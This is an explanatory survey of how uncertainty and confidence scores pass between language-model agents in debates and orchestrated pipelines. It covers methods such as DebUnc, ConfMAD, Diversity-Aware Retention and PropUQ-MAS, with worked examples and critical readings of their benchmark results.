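The other channel bypasses the text. When a language model writes a token, it assigns an attention weight to every earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. A token with a larger weight has more influence on what the model writes next. DebUnc multiplies the weight wᵢ of each token in agent j's answer by mⱼ = 1/uⱼ, the inverse of that agent's uncertainty. It then rescales the results so that the answers together keep the attention they had before:

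new weight of token i = wᵢ × mⱼ × (Σw / Σwm)

Both sums run over all tokens in the agents' answers. The question and the instructions keep their original weights. (Yoffe and colleagues write in one place that they divide by mⱼ, but their formula and their worked figure both multiply.)

Suppose the three answers to the arithmetic problem start with a total attention weight of 0.20 each, and the rest of the prompt has 0.40. The two channels then treat them as follows:

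| Answer | Uncertainty | Confidence in prompt | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.8 | 0.295 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 89 (right) | 0.146 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 65 | 0.314 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In the DebUnc example, the agent that had answered 69.8 switched to 89.

The system rescales attention only to answers from the previous round, because an agent's earlier confidence may be out of date once it has revised its answer. One variant rescales attention only to other agents' answers, and another also includes the receiver's own previous answer. Both need access to the model's code, which rules out most commercial models.

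Lowering the attention to an answer also doesn't remove all of its influence. Yoffe and colleagues point out that a model reads its prompt in order, so an answer near the top can affect how the model represents the answers below it. The system adjusts attention only afterwards, when the model writes its reply.

### How much the scores helped

Yoffe and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B and repeated some on Llama-3-8B, both small open-weight models. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and randomly generated arithmetic. They drew 100 questions from each and ran every configuration five times.

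DebUnc also includes an artificial metric, the oracle, which is based on whether an answer is actually right. In the prompt, right answers get a confidence score of 10 and wrong ones get a 1. In the attention channel, a wrong answer gets a multiplier 100,000 times smaller than a right one, so it has almost no influence unless all the answers are wrong.

| Metric | Channel | Mistral-7B accuracy | Llama-3-8B accuracy |
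|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain debate | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | Prompt | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | Attention, others' answers | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | Attention, all answers | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TokenSAR | Prompt | 0.53 | – |
| TokenSAR | Attention, others' answers | 0.54 | – |
| TokenSAR | Attention, all answers | 0.54 | – |
| Oracle | Prompt | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Oracle | Attention, others' answers | 0.64 | 0.73 |
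| Oracle | Attention, all answers | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With a real metric, the best result is 2 points above plain debate on Mistral and 1 point above it on Llama. The 95% confidence intervals for Mistral overlap (0.55 ± 0.02 against 0.53 ± 0.01), and they only reflect variation between runs on the same 100 questions. With the oracle, the gain on Mistral is 14 points, so most of the potential benefit depends on an estimator that doesn't exist yet.

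The real metrics ranked answers only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.627 for entropy and 0.617 for TokenSAR. Yoffe and colleagues fitted trend lines to the Mistral results and found that accuracy rose with AUROC in every channel, but much more steeply for attention to all answers (a slope of 0.59) than for the prompt (0.17). On the steeper line, a 0.1 increase in AUROC goes with about 6% higher accuracy relative to plain debate. Neither real metric averaged above 0.72 on any benchmark, while the oracle has an AUROC of exactly 1. The lines therefore mostly connect two clusters of points, and they are weak evidence of how an estimator between them, with an AUROC of 0.85 for example, would perform.

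The oracle also separates right and wrong answers by a wider margin than entropy does, which AUROC doesn't measure. The average entropy of wrong answers was only about 1.26 times that of right ones, so a typical wrong answer lost about a fifth of its attention relative to a right one. A metric that ranked every answer correctly but left a gap this narrow would probably help less than the oracle did.

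### An informative score and a receiver that responds to it

A confidence score helps only if it is informative and the receiving agent uses it well. The oracle tests isolate the second condition because their scores are perfect. Mistral's accuracy rose by only 4 points when these scores were in the prompt, compared with 14 when the same information was applied through the attention weights, so the receivers made poor use of the scores in the prompt.

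One of the published debates, on a medical question about heart valves, shows how this can happen. One agent had the right answer and two had the same wrong one. The prompt for one of the mistaken agents listed a confidence of 10 for the right answer and 1 for the other mistaken agent's answer. The agent kept its answer anyway, citing the "consensus of other agents". It changed its answer a round later, when both other agents had the right answer with a confidence of 10.

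Following the scores closely helps a receiver only if the scores are good. Suppose two search agents read the page with the misprint and answer 1978, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, while a third checks the land register and answers 1987 with an uncertainty of 0.3. If each answer starts with an attention weight of 0.20, the formula raises the two wrong ones to 0.26 and lowers the right one to 0.09.

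AUROC over a whole benchmark can also overstate how informative a score is in a debate. A metric that gave all three agents 0.1 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones would have a good AUROC, because agents are wrong more often on hard questions, but it would never help them choose between their answers. A metric is useful in a debate when it gives the agent with the right answer a better score than the others on the same question.

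### ConfMAD: making two models' scores comparable

Lin and Hooi (2025) measured this directly in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, using a system called ConfMAD that pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each agent first answers alone and receives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The agents then take turns for two rounds, reading the whole debate so far, with instructions to pay special attention to the scores. If they still disagree, the system takes the answer with the higher confidence.

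The confidence is either a number the model states or one computed from the probabilities of its answer tokens. Lin and Hooi usually recalibrated it on separate labelled questions. The most reliable method was Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score into an estimated probability that the answer is right.

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Benchmark | No confidence | Token-based, Platt | Stated, Platt |
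|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIGGSM (hard arithmetic) | 0.621 | 0.632 | 0.655 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 0.693 | 0.747 | 0.730 |
| Phi-4 | Big-Bench Hard | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.834 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.784 |

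These gains are larger than those of DebUnc with real metrics, but part of them could come from how the system picks a final answer when its two agents disagree. Without confidence scores, it picks at random. The accuracy of the individual agents is a better test of whether the messages helped. On MMLU with Llama, the average of the two agents' final accuracies rose by about 4 points, while the system's accuracy rose by 5, so most of that gain came from the agents revising their answers better. A debate can still be less accurate than its stronger agent alone. Phi-4 alone scored 0.760 on BIGGSM, higher than any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini.

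Lin and Hooi also counted how often the agent with the right answer had the higher confidence score when the agents disagreed. For GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, with uncalibrated token-based scores, this share fell from 61% in the initial round to 27% after one round of debate. Accuracy was 0.801, slightly lower than without confidence scores. Platt scaling raised the shares to 67% and 57%, and accuracy to 0.835.

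Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of a single model's scores unchanged. But if one model usually outputs 95 and the other 80, putting both on the same scale can change which appears more confident. On the same MMLU debates, stated confidence reached 0.829 without calibration and 0.834 with it. On MATH with Llama, the uncalibrated version did slightly better.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

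Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that DebUnc and ConfMAD concentrate on producing scores and neglect how agents interpret them. This criticism is fair for scores written into the prompt, but less so for DebUnc's attention channel, which needs no interpretation. They instead train the agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

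The analysis starts from a mathematical model of debate by Choi and colleagues, in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever an agent gives that answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If three of the next five answers are right, the counts become 9 and 6 and the belief is still 0.6. With identical agents, the expected belief never changes, so debate neither helps nor hurts on average.

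Weighting answers by confidence can change this. If right answers have a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the same five answers bring the counts to 9.6 and 5.6, and the belief rises to about 0.63. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer increases if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. The proof also assumes that the receivers weight answers by confidence, which real agents may not do.

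The training addresses both conditions. An agent states a confidence w, which the system maps to a value between 0 and 1, and receives a reward proportional to

z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when w equals the true probability of being right. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average of −0.61 and stating 0.9 gives −0.76. To teach the agents to use one another's scores, the training also shows them earlier answers with their confidences and adds a reward for revising to the right answer.

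Zhu and colleagues tested five agents over five rounds, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In some configurations, they diversified the starting answers by drawing ten candidates and choosing five with as many different answers as possible. The table gives average accuracy over their six benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
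| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start, trained without confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Diverse start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Plain debate does worse than voting, so it is a weak baseline. The comparison between voting and the trained agents is also uneven, because the training covered four of the six benchmarks. The last two rows are a better test of the confidence reward, since the agents were trained in both. The difference is 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

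### Choosing which messages to pass on

Confidence can also determine which messages agents exchange. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites systems that use confidence to decide whether to start a debate. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present Diversity-Aware Retention (DAR), which combines uncertainty scores with message selection based mainly on disagreement.

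DAR includes each answer's average negative log-probability and the previous round's majority answer in the prompt. A separate language model then picks the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority. It returns only the message numbers, and the system forwards those messages unchanged. If it picks none, the agents receive all the messages.

Nguyen and colleagues justify this with a formula for how many independent answers N correlated ones are equivalent to, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two. Eight answers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, so repeating the majority view adds little.

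They compared DAR with several alternatives on six benchmarks, using four agents and two rounds:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 52.9% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| Uncertainty score in prompt | 51.5% | 54.6% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Keep the most confident half | 52.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority vote without debate | 49.9% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
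| DAR | 55.9% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 71.1% |

Adding a score to the prompt changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, which is consistent with the small gains DebUnc got from putting scores in the prompt. Keeping only the most confident answers was riskier, and with Llama it reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 85% to 64%.

DAR did best on average with all four models, but the uncertainty scores contributed little. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them in tests with two models and two benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points, less than the variation between runs in most cases. With eight agents, DAR forwarded 23% to 32% fewer messages than plain debate on these benchmarks. The selection step still made the system about 9% slower on average.

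### Why higher accuracy does not bound the error of a message

The accuracies above are averages over benchmark questions, and an average can improve while the messages a receiver relies on get worse. Suppose a debate without scores gets 53 of 100 questions right and gives 20 answers high confidence, two of them wrong. With scores, the debate gets 55 questions right, but a few confident mistakes persuade other agents, and six of the 30 answers that now have high confidence are wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 points, while the error rate among high-confidence answers doubles from 10% to 20%.

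The theorem by Zhu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it is about the expected belief in the right answer. A debate can raise that expectation and still turn some right answers into wrong ones, as long as it corrects enough wrong answers.

DebUnc's scores are especially hard to convert into an error rate because three agents that are all wrong can get the same scores (4, 7 and 4) as the agents in the arithmetic example. ConfMAD's calibrated scores are closer to probabilities, but Lin and Hooi fitted them to answers from the initial round, before the agents had influenced one another. A guarantee would also need a fixed rule for accepting messages and a proof that covers new questions, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide.

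## Whether uncertainty survives a relay between two agents

DebUnc passes along a measured uncertainty score with each answer. Most systems pass on only the text, often through an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents and combines their replies. A developer who wants an uncertainty estimate for the final answer will probably measure it at the orchestrator, because the orchestrator produces that answer. This works only if the subagents' uncertainty has reached the orchestrator in some form.

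*Lost in Communication*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether uncertainty survives a relay in the smallest possible system, where a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. The experiment applies four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that require the subagent to recall stored knowledge, estimate a magnitude or use a tool. The two agents' uncertainty scores correlated only weakly, even with the relayed content held fixed. The paper calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty", meaning that the sender's uncertainty signal weakens before the receiver can use it.

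The published abstract omits the correlation coefficients and the names of the models and estimators, so it is unclear how weak the correlation was or whether it varied between tasks. A weak correlation also doesn't prove that the orchestrator's score predicts errors less well than the subagent's. If the subagent's score was a poor predictor, losing it matters little, and an orchestrator that recognises an absurd date might even predict errors better. Comparing the two scores would require the AUROC of each, measured against the correct answers.

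### How copying hides a doubt

Suppose the search agent is now a subagent. It assigns a probability of 55% to 1978 and 45% to 1987, and sends "1978" to the orchestrator. The orchestrator has to report the date the subagent found, and writes 1978 with a token probability of 99%.

| Agent | Probability of 1978 | Entropy | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | 0.55 | 0.69 nats | Confidence in the date |
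| Orchestrator | 0.99 | 0.06 nats | Confidence in copying the date |

Both numbers can be well calibrated. The orchestrator is almost certain to copy the message correctly, but its 99% measures only faithfulness to the message and leaves out the subagent's doubt about the date. It would have copied the date just as confidently if the subagent had been 97% sure. Over many questions, the subagent's confidence might range from 0.5 to 1 while the orchestrator's stays near 0.99 and varies for unrelated reasons, such as the format of the date. The two would then correlate weakly.

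Sampling has the same problem if it starts after the hand-off. Ten replies from the orchestrator to the same message will nearly all contain 1978, so the semantic entropy will be close to 0. If the system reruns both agents ten times, four or five of the runs should give 1987, which reveals the uncertainty again. This requires ten complete runs, though, and a rerun is not always possible.

Measuring uncertainty at the subagent, before it settles on an answer, takes fewer resources. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that samples several completions from a worker agent and uses their disagreement to decide the orchestrator's next step. The orchestrator receives the uncertainty signal, but the other agents may not. Xia and colleagues treat a system as a boundary case if it uses uncertainty to decide whether to call another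 model but doesn't pass the uncertainty to that model. For example, the orchestrator may call an analyst agent to double-check a date without passing on that 1987 was the alternative.

### From an unresolved choice to a premise

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the format of the hand-off causes the loss of uncertainty information. A search tool needs one query, a form needs one value in each field, and the next agent needs one plan to carry out. The sender therefore has to choose before it has resolved its doubts, and the receiver uses that choice as a premise for further work. They call the result confidence laundering, in which an uncertain decision arrives as a clean, valid object and looks more reliable than it is. For example, a field that contains "year built: 1978" passes every format check whether the agent was 55% or 97% sure.

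Their formal version treats the sender's state as a probability distribution over possible messages, and the interface as a rule that picks one of them. Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries and the interface sends the most likely one:

| Sender's state | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 nats | 1 |
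| Nearly tied | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.10 nats | 1 |

The receiver gets the same query in both cases, so any score it computes from the query alone must also be the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that estimating uncertainty again after the hand-off can't replace passing it on. The receiver may notice that a query looks weak, but it can't tell which of the two states produced it.

The argument is valid, but it applies only when two sender states produce the same message. Messages can still contain information about uncertainty on average, because some answers are more typical of a confused sender than others. The receiver may also be able to check the answer another way. An analyst agent with access to the land register can correct the date without learning how unsure the search agent was, but it has no reason to look up this date rather than another.

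A retrieved passage can hide a choice in the same way. In one example that Shi and colleagues constructed, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Neither statement is false, but the next agent has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

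Errors become harder to find by inspection as a message passes through more agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar inserted false facts at the first stage of a chain of agents and tracked them as they became derived figures and then narrative prose. They model this as a series of states and measure the probability that an error escapes at each boundary, which was 24.6% at the first and 48.3% at the second. Similarly, in the building inspection, a reader of the search agent's message can check 1978 against the register, but the letter to the owner may mention only a legal duty.

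### A carrier other than the text

Shi and colleagues propose sending what they call latent uncertainty, a signal derived from the sender's internal activations, along with the message. They describe three ways to do this. The lightest uses a probe to convert the activations into a risk score. A richer version encodes the sender's state as a few vectors and appends them to the receiver's input, where they act as extra tokens that don't correspond to readable text. The strongest sends part of the activations themselves, or the stored values that the model's attention mechanism uses to look back at earlier tokens.

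In a test of the idea, Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered HotpotQA questions by writing a search query and using the web results. It produced 20 samples per question, and each question was labelled as high or low uncertainty according to its semantic entropy. A second component then had to predict this label from what Qwen-1.5B passed on.

| Passed on with the final answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
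|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Carrier from internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Unlike the AUROC values in earlier sections, these measure how well the receiver can tell that the sender's answers varied, so a sender that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. In a related analysis of 600 questions, Shi and colleagues classed 79% as high uncertainty. If the same threshold applied here, a predictor that always answered "high" would do about as well as one that read the verbal description.

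The comparison is also weaker evidence against scores than it looks. The label comes from semantic entropy, so the receiver could predict it perfectly if the sender passed on its semantic entropy as a single number. The score in the experiment was evidently a worse predictor. AUROC depends only on the receiver's final ranking of the questions, so the sender could also use a probe to compute the number that produces this ranking and send that. Shi and colleagues' better argument for a richer carrier is that the receiver can't learn from a number why the sender was unsure or what to do about it, but the experiment didn't test whether the receiver chose the right response.

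### What the carrier requires of agents built on different models

A model's activations have meaning only within that model. Models may differ in their number of layers and the length of their internal vectors, and even models of the same size generally represent the same uncertainty with different patterns if they were trained separately. A receiving agent built on a different model would therefore need a trained translator. Connecting five models to one another would take 20 one-way translators, or ten if each model had one into and one out of a shared format. A new version of one model could make its translators useless.

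The method also requires access to the sender's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't give. Shi and colleagues accept that these requirements may rule out the method for closed models and for systems that mix models. They recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the messages.

Building every agent on one open model avoids the translation problem but makes the agents more likely to share mistakes. Of the three versions, only the probe score is easy to pass between different models, and computing it still requires access to the sender's internals. The receiver may then ignore the score, as Yoffe and colleagues found with confidence scores in the prompt. Formulas for propagating risk through a network, such as those in *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), also need a usable number from each sender.

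An orchestrator can keep its own record of how reliable each agent is, without asking the sender for anything. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) proposes that the orchestrator treat messages as noisy observations and update its own belief by the rules of probability. Suppose it starts at 50% that the building predates 1980. From past cases, it knows that the search agent reports a date before 1980 for 90% of such buildings and for 20% of newer ones. After the message "1978", its belief rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. This works with any model, but the record captures only the agent's average reliability, so the result is 82% whether the agent was almost certain of this date or barely favored it over another.

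### Sending evidence and open doubts in words

The search agent could instead write: "The listing page gives 1978. Another page gives 1987. I have not checked the land register." Any language model can read this, and so can the property manager. The receiver can also tell from it what to do next, which it can't do from 0.55 or a vector unless it has learned to interpret them.

Some evidence supports sending more than the conclusion. *What Do Agents Communicate?* reports that performance drops significantly when messages between agents lack reasoning and verification. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* compares sending probabilities with sending only the chosen action, in a synthetic problem and in a maze that agents solve together. Unbiased probabilities could be strictly more useful than actions, but biased ones could lose that advantage. An agent that says it is "90% sure" but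 is right 60% of the time may therefore do no better than one that sends only its answer.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most relevant test of message contents. In it, subagents can pause mid-task and ask the orchestrator to change their instructions or tools. Each message has three parts: a status covering progress, uncertainty and whatever is blocking the work; a request proposing a change; and evidence containing the main tool outputs that support the request.

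In one of their recorded runs, the subagent had to find Greenland's estimated population for 2020 as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. Its searches kept returning newer figures, including 56,699 for January 2024. If the subagent had passed that figure on, rounding to the nearest thousand would have given a wrong answer of 57,000. Instead, it reported that it had not found the right version of the page, described what its searches had returned, and asked for access to old versions. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query the page history. The subagent then found 56,081, which rounds to the correct final answer of 56,000.

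Feng and colleagues removed the status, request and evidence one at a time on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks whose circumstances can change while the agent works, and averaged two runs for each version. Every removal lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. They explain that without the tool outputs, the orchestrator can't judge whether the subagent's report is reliable or whether the requested change is justified.

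The paper shows the sizes of the drops only in a chart. Its other results on GAIA2 imply a set of 128 tasks, so five tasks more or fewer would change the success rate by about 4 points, and two runs are few for ranking the three parts. The ablation also measures task success, not calibration. Because the status combines uncertainty with progress and obstacles, removing it doesn't isolate the value of stating a doubt. The result is still a good reason to include tool outputs in a report, at least when the receiver has to decide whether to act on it.

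Evidence in words also has limits. Quoting the page with the misprint shows only that the page supports the date. The subagent also has to detect its uncertainty before it can report it. Feng and colleagues prompt their subagents to consider contacting the orchestrator about obstacles they can't resolve, but an agent that favours one date 55 to 45 may not classify this as an obstacle.

Longer messages also take up space in the receiver's context, the text it has to process at each step. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that a subagent's main value is what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, which is a reason to send only the two conflicting lines rather than the whole search history. The extra messages don't necessarily make a system more expensive overall. Feng and colleagues attribute about 9% of the cost per task to communication on GAIA2, and an estimated 35% on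 the research benchmark GAIA. Total cost was still 36% lower on GAIA2 and 11% lower on GAIA than with the cheaper of two other orchestration systems, because the subagents wasted less work.

A written doubt can also disappear at the next relay. If the orchestrator summarises the search agent's three sentences as "built in 1978", the analyst again receives the date without the doubt. A developer can reduce this risk by giving evidence and open doubts their own fields and having ordinary software copy them onward unchanged, so that preserving them doesn't depend on how each agent writes its summary.

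## Computing error risk across a network of agents: PropUQ-MAS

*PropUQ-MAS*, which a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Scale AI published in August 2026, keeps the uncertainty estimate outside the messages, so agents don't have to preserve it or see it. Ordinary software follows the execution graph while the agents work. Each time an agent produces an output, the software calculates the risk that the output is wrong, using the agent's own uncertainty and the risks of the messages it read.

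### The rule for combining risks

The method treats an output as wrong if the agent makes an error of its own, accepts an error from a message, or both. Three quantities describe this for an agent v and each sender p whose message it read:

- The local risk uᵥ is the probability that v makes an error of its own, regardless of what it received. Any estimator for single answers can supply this number.
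- The inherited risk rₚ is the total probability that p's message is wrong, including errors that p took over from other agents.
- The acceptance probability aₚᵥ is the probability that v accepts p's message when that message is wrong.

The rule follows in four steps:

1. An error passes from p to v only if p's message is wrong and v accepts it. This has probability aₚᵥ × rₚ, so no error passes from p with probability 1 − aₚᵥrₚ.
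2. Assume that errors pass from different senders independently of one another. The probability that none passes is then the product of these factors over all senders.
3. Assume that v's own errors are independent of the errors it accepts. Multiplying the product by 1 − uᵥ gives the probability that v's output is right.
4. Subtract this from 1 to get the risk of v's output:

rᵥ = 1 − (1 − uᵥ) × Πₚ (1 − aₚᵥ rₚ)

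Πₚ is the product over all senders p. An agent that read no messages has only its local risk, so r = u. The result for v becomes the inherited risk for any agent that reads v's message, so the software can calculate all the risks in one pass during the run.

Suppose the search agent, the analyst and the writer form a chain. Each has a local risk of 0.10, and each receiver accepts 90% of the wrong messages it gets.

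| Agent | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Analyst | 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.100) | 0.181 |
| Writer | 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.181) | 0.247 |

Each agent does its own step correctly 90% of the time, but the letter has almost a one in four chance of being wrong. If the writer reads critically and accepts only 20% of wrong messages, the final risk is 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.181) = 0.133. This is lower than the 0.181 risk of the conclusion the writer received, so risk doesn't have to grow at every step, though it can't fall below the writer's own error risk of 0.10.

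As a chain of identical agents gets longer, the risk levels off at u/(1 − (1 − u)a). If the local risk u is 0.10, this limit is about 0.53 when a is 0.9 and 0.12 when a is 0.2.

The rule also recovers the subagent's doubt about 1978, which was lost when the orchestrator copied the date. If the subagent has a local risk of 0.45, the orchestrator has a local risk of 0.01, and the orchestrator fully accepts the subagent's answer, the orchestrator's reply has a risk of 0.46.

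### How the software gets the acceptance score

After each output, a prompt tells the agent to rate each message it received from 0 to 1. A high score means the agent largely accepted or reused the message, and a low score means it criticised, revised or rejected it. The software uses this score as *a*.

In one published case, three agents calculate how many hours each of four painters spent on a mansion if the team worked three-eighths of a day, every day, for three weeks. The correct answer is 189 hours, but two agents divide this by four and get 47.25. A summarizer then has to choose the final answer.

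| Agent | Answer | Local risk | Summarizer's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths agent | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code agent | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The summarizer answers 47.25 with a local risk of only 0.10. The rule raises the risk to 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469, so the answer now looks doubtful.

The formula needs the probability that an agent accepts a message if the message is wrong. The acceptance score is slightly different. Nobody knows during a run which messages are wrong, so the agent reports only how much it relied on each one. *PropUQ-MAS* therefore tests the scores on cases where the sender was wrong. Receivers that gave scores in the lowest band repeated the sender's error 5.0% of the time, and those in the highest band 97.3%. This is good evidence that the scores rank messages in the right order, but the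 receiver might have made some of the repeated errors anyway, because agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

The scores also add little in most cases. When the team set every acceptance to 1 for Qwen3-8B, AUROC fell in all nine combinations of benchmark and layout, but by no more than 0.015 in eight of them. Most of the benefit evidently comes from counting the senders' uncertainty at all.

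The local risk has a similar problem. By definition it excludes errors that came in with the messages, but the software computes it from an answer the agent wrote after reading them. An analyst that notices two conflicting dates may therefore state a low confidence, and the rule then counts the same doubt twice by adding the senders' risks. The rule can also underestimate the risk when an agent is confident in an error, because it combines only the risks that agents report. In another published run, a planner correctly works out that 12 penguins remain on a beach, but a critic reinterprets the question, the refiner and the solver follow it, and the final answer is 16. The final risk is 0.738, mainly because the critic reported a local risk of 0.75. If the critic had reported 0.10, as the solver did, the final risk would have been about 0.37.

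### What the independence assumptions cost

Agents in a network often share sources, which breaks the assumption that errors from different senders are independent. Suppose the search agent's date is wrong with probability 0.20, the analyst and the writer make no errors of their own, and both accept whatever they read. If the writer reads both the date and the analyst's conclusion, it has two senders with a risk of 0.20 each, and the rule gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.36. The true risk is 0.20, because the only possible error is the search agent's, which the analyst repeats.

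The overstatement grows with the number of connections. If four agents each read the outputs of all earlier agents, and only the first can make an error, the rule gives risks of 0.20, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.59. The true risk is 0.20 for all four.

Dependence can also make the rule underestimate risk. If two senders are each wrong 20% of the time but never on the same question, at least one of them is wrong 40% of the time, but the rule still gives 36%. The rule can also underestimate risk when the second assumption fails. The team acknowledges that misleading context may make an agent more likely both to accept an error and to make one of its own.

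There is a bound that needs neither assumption. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

rᵥ ≤ uᵥ + Σₚ aₚᵥ rₚ

under any dependence. For the writer with two senders, this gives 0.40. The true risk must also be at least as large as the largest single term, here 0.20, so the two limits are 0.20 and 0.40, and a shared source puts the truth at the lower one. In the chain of three agents, the sums are 0.190 for the analyst and 0.271 for the writer, only slightly above the results of the rule. With many agents, however, the sum soon exceeds 1 and says nothing.

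The bound holds only if u, a and r are true probabilities. Suppose three agents in a chain each state a local risk of 0.05 and accept everything, which gives a bound of 0.15. If the first agent is actually wrong 25% of the time, the bound fails before the second agent starts. The tests of Qwen2.5-32B on maths and trivia questions showed that such a gap is realistic for stated confidence. A developer who wants a bound on errors would therefore have to measure the inputs on labelled runs. The team suggests calibrating the estimates when such data are available, but uses the raw numbers in its own experiments.

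### How well the propagated risk ranks wrong answers

The experiments arrange four agents in three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another. In the hierarchical layout, maths, science and code agents answer separately and a summarizer combines their answers. In the decentralized layout, the agents have no fixed roles and read one another's answers. The benchmarks are GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MBPP-Plus (short Python functions that must pass tests). The main results cover Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with local risk taken from either the probability of the token sequence or stated confidence.

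Besides AUROC, the team reports the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much a score helps someone who discards the riskiest outputs first. One removes outputs in order of decreasing risk, records the accuracy of those that remain after each removal, and takes the area under the resulting curve. PRR compares this area with those for random removal and for a perfect score:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for a perfect score − area for random removal)

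A perfect score has a PRR of 1, random removal has a PRR of 0, and a score that tends to remove right answers first has a negative PRR. In the AUROC example, the search agent's two wrong dates had scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and its three right dates had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Accuracy starts at 0.60 and becomes 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the riskiest dates are removed one by one, for an average of 0.80. A perfect score would average 0.87 and random removal 0.60, so PRR is 0.20/0.27, or about 0.75.

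These are the AUROCs for the final answers with Qwen3-8B. In each pair, the first value comes from the last agent's local uncertainty alone and the second from the propagated risk.

| Layout | Benchmark | Sequence probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | GSM8K | 0.605 → 0.625 | 0.505 → 0.680 |
| Sequential | MBPP-Plus | 0.583 → 0.648 | 0.562 → 0.577 |
| Sequential | MedQA | 0.754 → 0.842 | 0.600 → 0.791 |
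| Hierarchical | GSM8K | 0.664 → 0.717 | 0.516 → 0.577 |
| Hierarchical | MBPP-Plus | 0.619 → 0.719 | 0.580 → 0.630 |
| Hierarchical | MedQA | 0.658 → 0.711 | 0.604 → 0.722 |
| Decentralized | GSM8K | 0.728 → 0.768 | 0.486 → 0.563 |
| Decentralized | MBPP-Plus | 0.701 → 0.726 | 0.511 → 0.583 |
| Decentralized | MedQA | 0.812 → 0.821 | 0.718 → 0.854 |

AUROC for the final answer rose in 52 of 54 comparisons across the three main models, and in 15 of 18 with the larger Qwen3-14B.

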